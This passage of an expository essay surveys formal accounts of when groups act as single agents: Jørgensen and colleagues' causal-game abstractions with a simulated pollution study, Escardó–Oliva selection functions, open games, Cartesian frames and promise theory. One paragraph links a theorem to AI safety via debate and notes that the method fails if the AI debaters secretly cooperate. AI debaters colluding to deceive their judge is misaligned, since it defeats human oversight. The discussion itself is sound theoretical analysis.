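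Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner can go left or right. It reaches a dirty room 20 per cent of the time if it goes left and 70 per cent if it goes right, and otherwise ends up in a clean one. It gets a reward 90 per cent of the time in the dirty room and 10 per cent in the clean one. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for left and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for right, so the actor goes right. If someone swaps the two rooms' chances of a reward, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor goes left.

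The robot picks the action with the higher expected reward no matter how we change these probabilities. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a strong abstraction of the actor and critic together.

This solves a puzzle about incentives. Researchers use the arrows in a causal diagram to test whether a single agent has an incentive to influence some part of its environment. When applied to the actor and the critic separately, the test suggests that neither has an incentive to influence which room the robot reaches, although the robot as a whole plainly steers towards the room with the higher reward. Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested in 2023 that one could draw the system as a single agent, but gave no argument for doing so.

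The result depends on the critic being right about both actions. A critic isn't penalised for misjudging an action that the actor never takes. With the original rewards, it might correctly predict 0.26 for left and wrongly predict 0 for right. The actor would then always go left, the critic's predictions would be as accurate as possible for the action taken, and neither could gain by changing alone. But the robot would miss most of the reward it could get. The proof avoids this case by specifying a critic that predicts correctly for both actions. A real system would normally have to try both to learn those predictions.

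The simpler model also leaves out the critic. If an engineer installs a critic that always rates left more highly, the robot will go left even when going right gives more reward, so it is a reward-maximising agent only as long as nobody tampers with its parts. No intervention in the simpler model corresponds to installing this critic.

### When no new agent can appear

The actor and the critic both adapt when their circumstances change. A further theorem shows that a whole can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts adapts in this way, that is, if each part follows a fixed rule, as the thermostat does. Such a rule may respond to observations but never changes when other mechanisms change. The theorem assumes that the simpler model is a strong abstraction and that it records the whole's observations without losing any detail.

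Because the abstraction is strong, we can produce any setting of the other mechanisms in the simpler model by intervening in the detailed model. The parts follow the same rules whichever of these interventions we make, so the whole responds to any given observation in the same way. The simpler model is accurate, so it must predict the same response under every setting.

The condition about observations matters because losing detail can make a fixed rule look flexible. Suppose a shop assistant gives a discount to students, and our simpler model records only whether each customer is young. If the local university closes, fewer young customers will be students. The assistant will then seem to have become less generous to young people, although the rule has not changed.

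The theorem doesn't apply to firms or electorates, because their members adapt. Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first example of its kind and suggest that such results could support a proposed safety method in which two AI systems debate in front of a judge. The method works only if the debaters don't secretly cooperate. Once its training stops, a network follows a fixed rule from input to output, but by this definition it isn't itself a non-trivial agent. If the model includes training, the theorem no longer applies, because the debaters adapt to each other during training.

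### Five countries and their pollution

Real groups will rarely match a single agent exactly. To measure how close a group comes, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, and compared three voting rules. Each country decides how much to pollute, and each citizen has the utility

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution and Q is the total for all five. The number a measures how much the citizen benefits from pollution, perhaps through jobs in industry, b how quickly that benefit tails off, and d how much the citizen suffers from the world's total. All three vary from citizen to citizen.

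Each intervention, which could represent a tax or a campaign against pollution, lowers every citizen's value of *a* by up to 0.1. The starting values are between 0.35 and 0.65. The countries then adjust to each other until they reach an equilibrium.

In the simpler model, there are no citizens. Each country is an agent with a utility function of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². If it chooses its best level of pollution given what the others do, then

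q = α/2 − δQ,

where α = A/B measures how keen the country is to pollute and δ = D/B how much it cuts back when the world's total is higher. Suppose there are only two countries, both with α = 12 and δ = 0.5. Each produces 3 units, which makes 6 in total. If a campaign lowers the first country's α to 8, its pollution falls to 1.5. The second country's rises to 3.5, because the world's total has fallen to 5. When the simpler model is accurate, we can predict the second country's response without knowing anything about its citizens.

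The three voting rules differ in how they turn citizens' preferences into a decision.

- Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule (VCG), citizens report a, b and d, and the country picks the level of pollution with the highest total utility. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays for the loss this causes the others, which makes honesty the best policy. The second-price auction for the workshop was a simple case.
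- Under median voting, each citizen votes for a level of pollution and the country adopts the median.
- Under random dictatorship, the country picks one citizen by lottery and follows that citizen's preferences.

Under VCG, the two models match exactly. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form, in which A, B and D are the sums of the citizens' a, b and d. This is Harsanyi's method with equal weights. Jørgensen and colleagues consider VCG unrealistic but use it to check their method, since they know the right answer in advance.

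Median voting avoids the cycles behind Arrow's theorem because the citizens' preferences are single-peaked. If the same person were always the median voter, the country would behave exactly like that person. But a campaign can make someone else the median voter, so one fixed utility function may not describe the country both before and after the campaign.

### Fitting the simpler model

One observed outcome can't determine both α and δ. To estimate δ for a country, Jørgensen and colleagues kept its own citizens' preferences fixed, changed preferences in other countries ten times, and measured how the country's pollution varied with the world's total. They then trained a neural network to convert the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences into an α for each country, using 1,000 random interventions for training and another 500 for testing. This method assumes that a campaign affects α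 but not δ, which is certain only for VCG.

For random dictatorship, δ had to be estimated differently, as the average of d/b among the country's citizens. A country that happens to draw a keen polluter as its dictator increases both its own pollution and the world's total, so the two would appear to rise together even if every dictator cut back when the total rose.

A baseline prediction was made by assuming that the interventions had no effect. The table gives the average error in predicting each country's pollution, added up over the five countries.

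| Voting rule | Error of the simpler model | Error of the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictatorship | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

For comparison, total pollution under VCG would be about 8.3 before any campaign if every citizen had average values of a, b and d. The remaining error for VCG must come from the network's imperfect learning, because the simpler model is exact. The error for median voting is only 0.08 larger, so a country that uses this rule behaves almost like a single agent of the assumed form.

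Random dictatorship did worse than the baseline in all five countries. Once a country has drawn its dictator, it behaves exactly like that citizen, who is an agent with the kind of utility function that the simpler model assumes. But nobody knows in advance who the dictator will be, so any single prediction will often be far off. The experiment scored single predictions, but the definition of an abstraction compares probabilities, and a simpler model that also drew each country's preferences by lottery might match those well. So the large error shows that such a country isn't one agent with fixed preferences. The same is true of Alice and Bob under linear pooling.

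### What a good fit proves

We can rearrange the equation for a country's pollution as α = 2(q + δQ), so we can find values of α that exactly reproduce whatever the five countries do. The network's low error for median voting shows that the vote's results depend on citizens' preferences in a way the network can learn, but not that the country's preferences reflect those of its citizens.

Suppose a government polluted more whenever its citizens wanted less pollution. The network could learn to raise α after a successful campaign, and its predictions might be excellent. The country would look like an agent that violates the Pareto condition. The definition of an abstraction allows this because Jørgensen and colleagues deliberately put few restrictions on how to translate interventions. They believe any further restrictions should depend on the context.

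The network also receives information about every country's citizens when it sets each country's α, so it could learn some of the countries' reactions to each other, which the utility functions are supposed to explain. A stricter test would calculate each country's α from its own citizens alone. It would also compare the simpler model's predictions with those of a network trained to predict pollution directly, with no agents in it, because a baseline that assumes campaigns have no effect is easy to beat.

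Dennett's test favours short descriptions, and this one isn't short. The network has about 260,000 adjustable numbers, although three sums per country would be enough for VCG. Describing a country by α and δ is simpler than listing its citizens, but some of the complexity has moved into the translation between the two descriptions.

Jørgensen and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and put simplicity ahead of realism. All the simulated citizens have utility functions of the same form, which is also assumed for countries, and the same 1,000 citizens appear in training and testing. We therefore can't tell how well the method would work for real voters, or for campaigns that changed people's minds much more.

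The study also leaves out a country's influence on its own citizens. Governments tax people and run campaigns to change their behaviour, but in its models every intervention comes from outside. The country and its citizens appear in separate models, so they can't be players in the same game.

### Intent in a single choice

A reader commenting on Jan Kulveit's post proposed a toy model in which a choice shows intent if some belief and utility function would make it uniquely best. The model doesn't need to predict the effects of interventions. The word "uniquely" prevents a stone from counting as showing intent, because if every outcome has the same utility, no choice is better than the rest.

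We can apply the test to any set of players by treating their decisions as one joint decision and everyone else's as part of the world. If the only uncertainty is the chance that the choices themselves create, we can plot each available choice as a point whose coordinates are the probabilities of its outcomes. Under the reader's general condition, a choice shows intent only if a flat surface can touch the region spanned by these points at that point alone. In the earlier example with two coins, HH, HT, TH and TT are corners of the region, so each passes. The double toss fails because it lies in the middle of the region, where no such surface can touch it.

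The test is much easier to pass when there are outsiders. Suppose there are three players, and the first two choose heads while the third tosses a coin. All three together fail, because the group could do at least as well by choosing a definite face for the third coin. But the third player alone passes, because we can suppose that this player wants the first coin to show heads and believes it will do so only if the third player tosses. Since the model allows such strange beliefs, any choice by a group that leaves somebody out can pass in this game.

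The two approaches also disagree about the friends who meet at the worse café. Their joint choice shows intent in the toy model, because it would be uniquely best for a pair that preferred that café. They fail the other test because a pair with their actual preferences would never go there. In the toy model, even unconnected people in a shopping centre can show collective intent, if each makes a definite choice and we invent a utility function that favours exactly those purchases. The reader thought that a full theory would first need a better account of single agents, and perhaps a way to measure how much agency something has.

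## Players and teams in compositional game theory

Jørgensen and colleagues start with a complete causal game and look for a simpler one that can replace it. Compositional game theory instead describes each player separately, before anyone has specified the rest of the game, and gives rules for joining players together. This requires deciding what type of object a player is, and theorists have tried several answers.

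### Choosing a move from a table of outcomes

Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, represent a player by a *selection function*. If X is the set of available moves and R is the set of possible outcomes, a selection function has the type

(X → R) → X.

A selection function takes a table that gives the outcome of each move and returns one of the moves. For example, a driver who always wants the cheapest petrol has a selection function that takes a list of stations with their prices and returns the station with the lowest price. If the prices change, the driver may go somewhere else, but the selection function stays the same.

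Suppose the driver can choose only the station, and the owner of all the stations then decides which fuel to sell. Station A has fuels at £1.40 and £1.90 a litre, while station B has fuels at £1.55 and £1.70. The owner will sell the more expensive fuel at either station. The driver therefore goes to B and pays £1.70, because A would charge £1.90.

To combine any two players who move in turn, let ε be the first player's selection function, δ the second's, and q(x, y) the outcome when they choose x and y. If the first player chooses x, the second will answer with

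yₓ = δ(q(x, ·)),

where q(x, ·) is the table of outcomes that are still possible after x. The first player foresees these answers and chooses

a = ε(x ↦ q(x, yₓ)).

The pair's moves are then a and yₐ. Game theorists call this way of reasoning from the last move to the first *backward induction*.

The procedure takes a table of outcomes for pairs of moves and returns a pair of moves. So the two players together also have a selection function, and they can be combined with a third player in the same way. The rule is also associative. As long as we keep the order of play, the first player foresees what the second will do and the second foresees what the third will do, whichever two we combine first. Escardó and Oliva show that the rule works for an endless sequence of players, provided that finitely many moves settle the outcome of every play.

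### The same outcomes, a different choice

The pair can still behave quite differently from its members. Suppose the first player picks L or R, and the second sees this choice and picks l or r. Each outcome is a pair of payoffs, with the first player's listed first, and each player wants to maximize their own.

| Moves | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L, then l | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| L, then r | (0, −1) | (1, 2) |
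| R, then l | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| R, then r | (1, 2) | (0, −1) |

In game 1, the second player would answer L with l and R with r. The first player gets 2 from L and 1 from R, so they pick L, and the pair reaches (2, 1). In game 2, the second player would answer L with r and R with l. The first player gets 1 from L and 3 from R, so they pick R, and the pair reaches (3, 0).

Both games have the same four outcomes, so if the pair had a strict ranking of outcomes and could choose both moves, it would reach the same outcome each time. No such ranking describes the pair, but the pair still has a selection function, because a selection function can depend on which moves lead to which outcomes.

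A ranking with ties would fit these two games if it put (2, 1) and (3, 0) joint first, which seems reasonable because the players disagree about which is better. But ties don't help in general. Suppose L leads to a choice between (2, 2) and (0, 3), and R leads to a choice between (3, 0) and (1, 1). The second player would choose (0, 3) after L and (1, 1) after R, so the first player picks R and they end up with (1, 1). If we swap (0, 3) with (1, 1), they end up with (2, 2) instead. A ranking that fits both games must treat (1, 1) and (2, 2) as equally good, which violates the Pareto condition because both players prefer (2, 2).

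Escardó and Oliva also describe a player by the outcome they want from each table, without saying which move they make, and call this a *quantifier*. Quantifiers combine in sequence if there is always a single best outcome. But the first player in our games cares only about the first number, so for them (2, 5) is as good as (2, 1). When a player can have several equally good outcomes, Escardó and Oliva see no way to define the combination. Quantifiers are therefore closer to goals than descriptions that only specify a move, but harder to combine.

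Ties are also a problem for selection functions. A selection function can return both moves when a player is indifferent between them, but *Sequential games and nondeterministic selection functions* (2018) proves that no selection function of this kind computes all the plays that backward induction allows.

### Joining pieces of a game

Selection functions combine most naturally when players take turns and see every earlier move. *Compositional Game Theory* (Ghani, Hedges and colleagues, 2016) introduced *open games* to cover simultaneous moves as well. An open game has a set of strategies and three functions.

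- The *play function* turns a strategy and an observation into a move.
- The *best-response function* identifies the best changes of strategy in a given *context*, which consists of what the players have observed and a table of what each move would lead to.
- The *coplay function* determines what the open game passes back to whoever moved earlier.

The coplay function, the least familiar of these, gives what one part of a game passes back to another. Suppose you give a friend money to buy you a bottle of champagne. Your friend sees the money, chooses a bottle and brings it back. Your friend's part of the game passes back the bottle, which determines how much you gain from handing over the money. *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) explains how to draw this. Wires running forwards carry moves, and wires running backwards carry each player's reasoning about what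 those moves will lead to.

When two open games run in sequence, the first game's move becomes the second game's observation. We find the first game's context by holding the second game's strategy fixed and working out what the first game would get back from each possible move. When the games run in parallel, we find each game's context by holding the other's move fixed. In both cases, a change of strategy is a best response for the composite game if each game's part of the change is a best response in that game's context.

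In an example from Ghani and colleagues, a tyre monopolist sets a price, and two rival car makers see it and simultaneously decide how much to produce. We can join the two car makers in parallel and then put the tyre maker in front of them. Grouping the players differently changes only how we bracket the list of strategies, so joining open games is effectively associative.

### Is the composite a player?

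The two car makers together are an open game, but that doesn't make them an agent, because the composite has no goal beyond those of the two firms. A strategy for the composite is a list with one strategy for each firm, and the list is an equilibrium if neither firm wants to change its own entry.

Ghani and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate, they get (2, 2), and if both defect, they get (1, 1). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting is better for each player whatever the other does, so both defect. A single agent choosing for both players would make both cooperate.

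A composite can also have no equilibrium. Suppose one player wants to match the other's choice, while the other wants their choices to differ. Whatever they choose, one of them will want to change, so the theory predicts no outcome unless it allows players to choose at random.

The composite may instead have too many equilibria. In game 1, backward induction leads only to (2, 1). But suppose the second player plans to pick r whatever happens. The first player then gets 0 from L and 1 from R, so R is the best choice, and r is the second player's best response to it. This is also an equilibrium in the theory of Ghani and colleagues, and it leads to (1, 2). It relies on a threat that the second player has no reason to carry out, since picking r after L gives −1 instead of 1. Two players combined through their selection functions always make definite moves, but the same players treated as an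 open game may have several equilibria or none.

*Towards Functorial Language-Games* (2018) describes an open game as "a piece of a game", which seems the best way to think of it. Some pieces contain no players, such as a rule that converts moves into payoffs. Pieces are closed under composition, so joining two of them gives another piece, but joining two decision-makers usually doesn't give a single decision-maker.

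We can't always tell from a finished open game how many players it has. If one person chooses among four prizes worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, the best response is to take the fourth prize, whatever the person's current choice. The prisoner's dilemma also has four combinations of strategies, and from any of them the best response is for both players to defect. If we match "both defect" with the fourth prize, the two games have the same structure, so they are equal in the basic version of the theory. Ghani and colleagues regard this as a technical side effect and note that a more elaborate version distinguishes the two games.

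Later researchers have mostly extended these theories to more kinds of game. *Bayesian open games* (2019) covers players who lack some relevant information, and *Higher-order Games with Dependent Types* (2022) lets the available moves depend on earlier ones. In *Selection Monad and Higher-Order Games* (2023), Oliva listed using probabilities to model irrational players as current work. The talk *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2025) presented a general form of selection function that can return something richer than a single move.

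The post *a typed language for agent coordination* (2026) introduces a language for describing how AI agents connect and communicate. Before the agents run, a compiler can check that their connections are well formed and, within limits, that the agents won't wait for each other forever. A group of agents could pass these checks without sharing a goal.

### Teams as sets of options

Cartesian frames describe what agents can do and leave out what they will choose. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of possible environments, and a table giving the outcome of each combination. Its example is a driver choosing a route, with numbers for how much she likes each outcome.

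| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver commits to avoiding the country road, she loses the last row but faces the same weather. Garrabrant and colleagues call the driver with fewer options an *additive subagent* of the original driver. A member of a team is a *multiplicative subagent* of the team. To get the member's frame from the team's, we move everyone else's choices into the environment. For one footballer, the environment includes the other ten players' choices, the opponents and the pitch.

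Garrabrant and colleagues prove that we can produce every subagent by first limiting the whole agent's options and then moving some of its remaining choices into the environment. The subagent relation is also transitive, so if an assistant is a subagent of the sales department and the department is a subagent of the company, the assistant is a subagent of the company.

Garrabrant also defines an operation that builds a team from its members. *Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* illustrates it with Jack, Kate and Luke, who each vote for or against a party. Jack has two options, and his environment is the other two people's votes. If we combine his frame with Kate's, the team has four options and its environment is Luke's vote. If the majority decides, Jack and Kate can guarantee a party, which neither could do alone. The team's options therefore differ from its members' options,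 whereas in Arrow's framework individuals and society rank the same options.

Combining frames always gives another frame, and the order and grouping make no difference. But the teams must not share members. If Kate belonged to two teams that we combined, the combined team could make her vote both ways at once, and the calculation would leave no possible outcomes.

The frames also have to contain enough detail. If we record only whether the party takes place, Jack's environment has three possibilities: the party fails whatever he does, his vote decides, or the party goes ahead whatever he does. This description also fits a voting system in which chance sometimes lets one person decide alone. When we combine Jack's and Kate's simplified frames, the result includes a case where both vote for the party and it fails because Luke had the power to decide. That can't happen under majority rule.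 We get the right team only if we combine the detailed frames first and simplify afterwards.

*Multiplicative Operations on Cartesian Frames* likens the team to a supervisor who controls two robots at once. A team's frame therefore describes what its members could do if they acted as one, whereas an open game describes what they might do when each acts separately. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team's frame includes the option for both to cooperate but doesn't specify whether they will.

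The frame is also too coarse to distinguish the two games with L and R. If the two players form a team with no outsiders, the team's frame is a list of the four outcomes they can bring about. The list is the same in both games, so we can't use it to predict that the players reach (2, 1) in one and (3, 0) in the other.

Garrabrant and colleagues want to add probabilities and utilities so that one can ask whether a team maximises expected utility, by the same standard as its members. This would help test whether rational people can form irrational groups, and the reverse. But someone would have to specify the team's utility function, which is the problem Alice and Bob faced when they tried to merge. Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open whether one can generate a useful set of subagents that is closed under their operations.

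### Agents that make promises

Promise theory defines agents by what they offer and accept. *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)* (Burgess, 2015) uses a version in which agents are all alike until they make promises. One agent can influence another only if it makes a promise and the other accepts it. For example, a company car park that promises ten spaces to twenty employees has promised too much, but this causes no difficulty until more than ten of them try to use it.

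Burgess replaces a set of agents with a "super-agent" to describe the same system on a larger scale. Agency can extend in two ways. An agent can contain the source of its intentions, like a restaurant that sets its own menu, or it can be attached and subordinate to a source elsewhere, like a branch that follows instructions from head office.

Promises can also express the relation "is part of", so a member and the whole could appear in the same diagram. For example, an employee could promise to work for a company that promises to pay wages. This makes promises better suited than selection functions to studying how a group and its members affect each other, because selection functions describe the pair and its two players in separate calculations. However, the promises don't show whether the company can change what its employees want.

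### Is closure easy because the types say so little?

All these theories let us combine objects into another of the same type, but perhaps only because the types require so little. The car park is an obvious example. Burgess accepts that observers can attribute agency to any process, "smart or dumb". He adds that this doesn't make agency less real or important, but it does mean that calling something an agent isn't very informative.

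Cartesian frames have a similar problem. If we swap the rows and columns of the driver's table, the weather becomes an agent with three options and the driver becomes its environment. The mathematics doesn't identify the driver as the one with goals. This supports Kulveit's complaint that frames represent actions but not intentions. Frames are closed because any set of options can be part of a larger set, whether or not anyone has goals.

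Selection functions at least specify what a player will do, but most of them don't correspond to any sensible goal. If a player has two moves and there are four possible outcomes, there are 65,536 selection functions, and only 384 of them always pick the better outcome according to some strict ranking. The others include "always pick the first move", which ignores the outcomes. *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* (2014) describes selection functions both as a generalised notion of rationality and as a generalised form of search. One program uses them to look for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Each "player" sets one variable, and backward induction amounts to trying possibilities and going back when they fail.

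If we accept only players with strict rankings, closure fails, as the two games with L and R showed. A compromise would be to count any finite sequence of such players as an agent. Closure and associativity would then follow automatically, because joining two sequences gives a longer one. The definition would still rule out some behaviour. In both games, (0, −1) is the second player's least favourite outcome, and the second player can always choose something better, so the pair never ends up there. "Always pick L and then l" wouldn't count as an agent, because a second player with a strict ranking would switch to r whenever it led to something better.

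But describing such an agent requires listing every member's ranking and the order in which they move. This is no simpler than describing the members separately, so Dennett's test gives us little reason to speak of a single agent.

The compromise also leaves out beliefs, because the rule for combining players assumes that the first player knows exactly how the second will respond. Suppose the first player in game 1 wrongly expects the second always to pick l. The first player picks R, hoping for 3, and gets 1 when the second answers with r. The pair's behaviour can still form a selection function, but to derive it we would need to represent what the first player believes about the second, as well as both players' selection functions.
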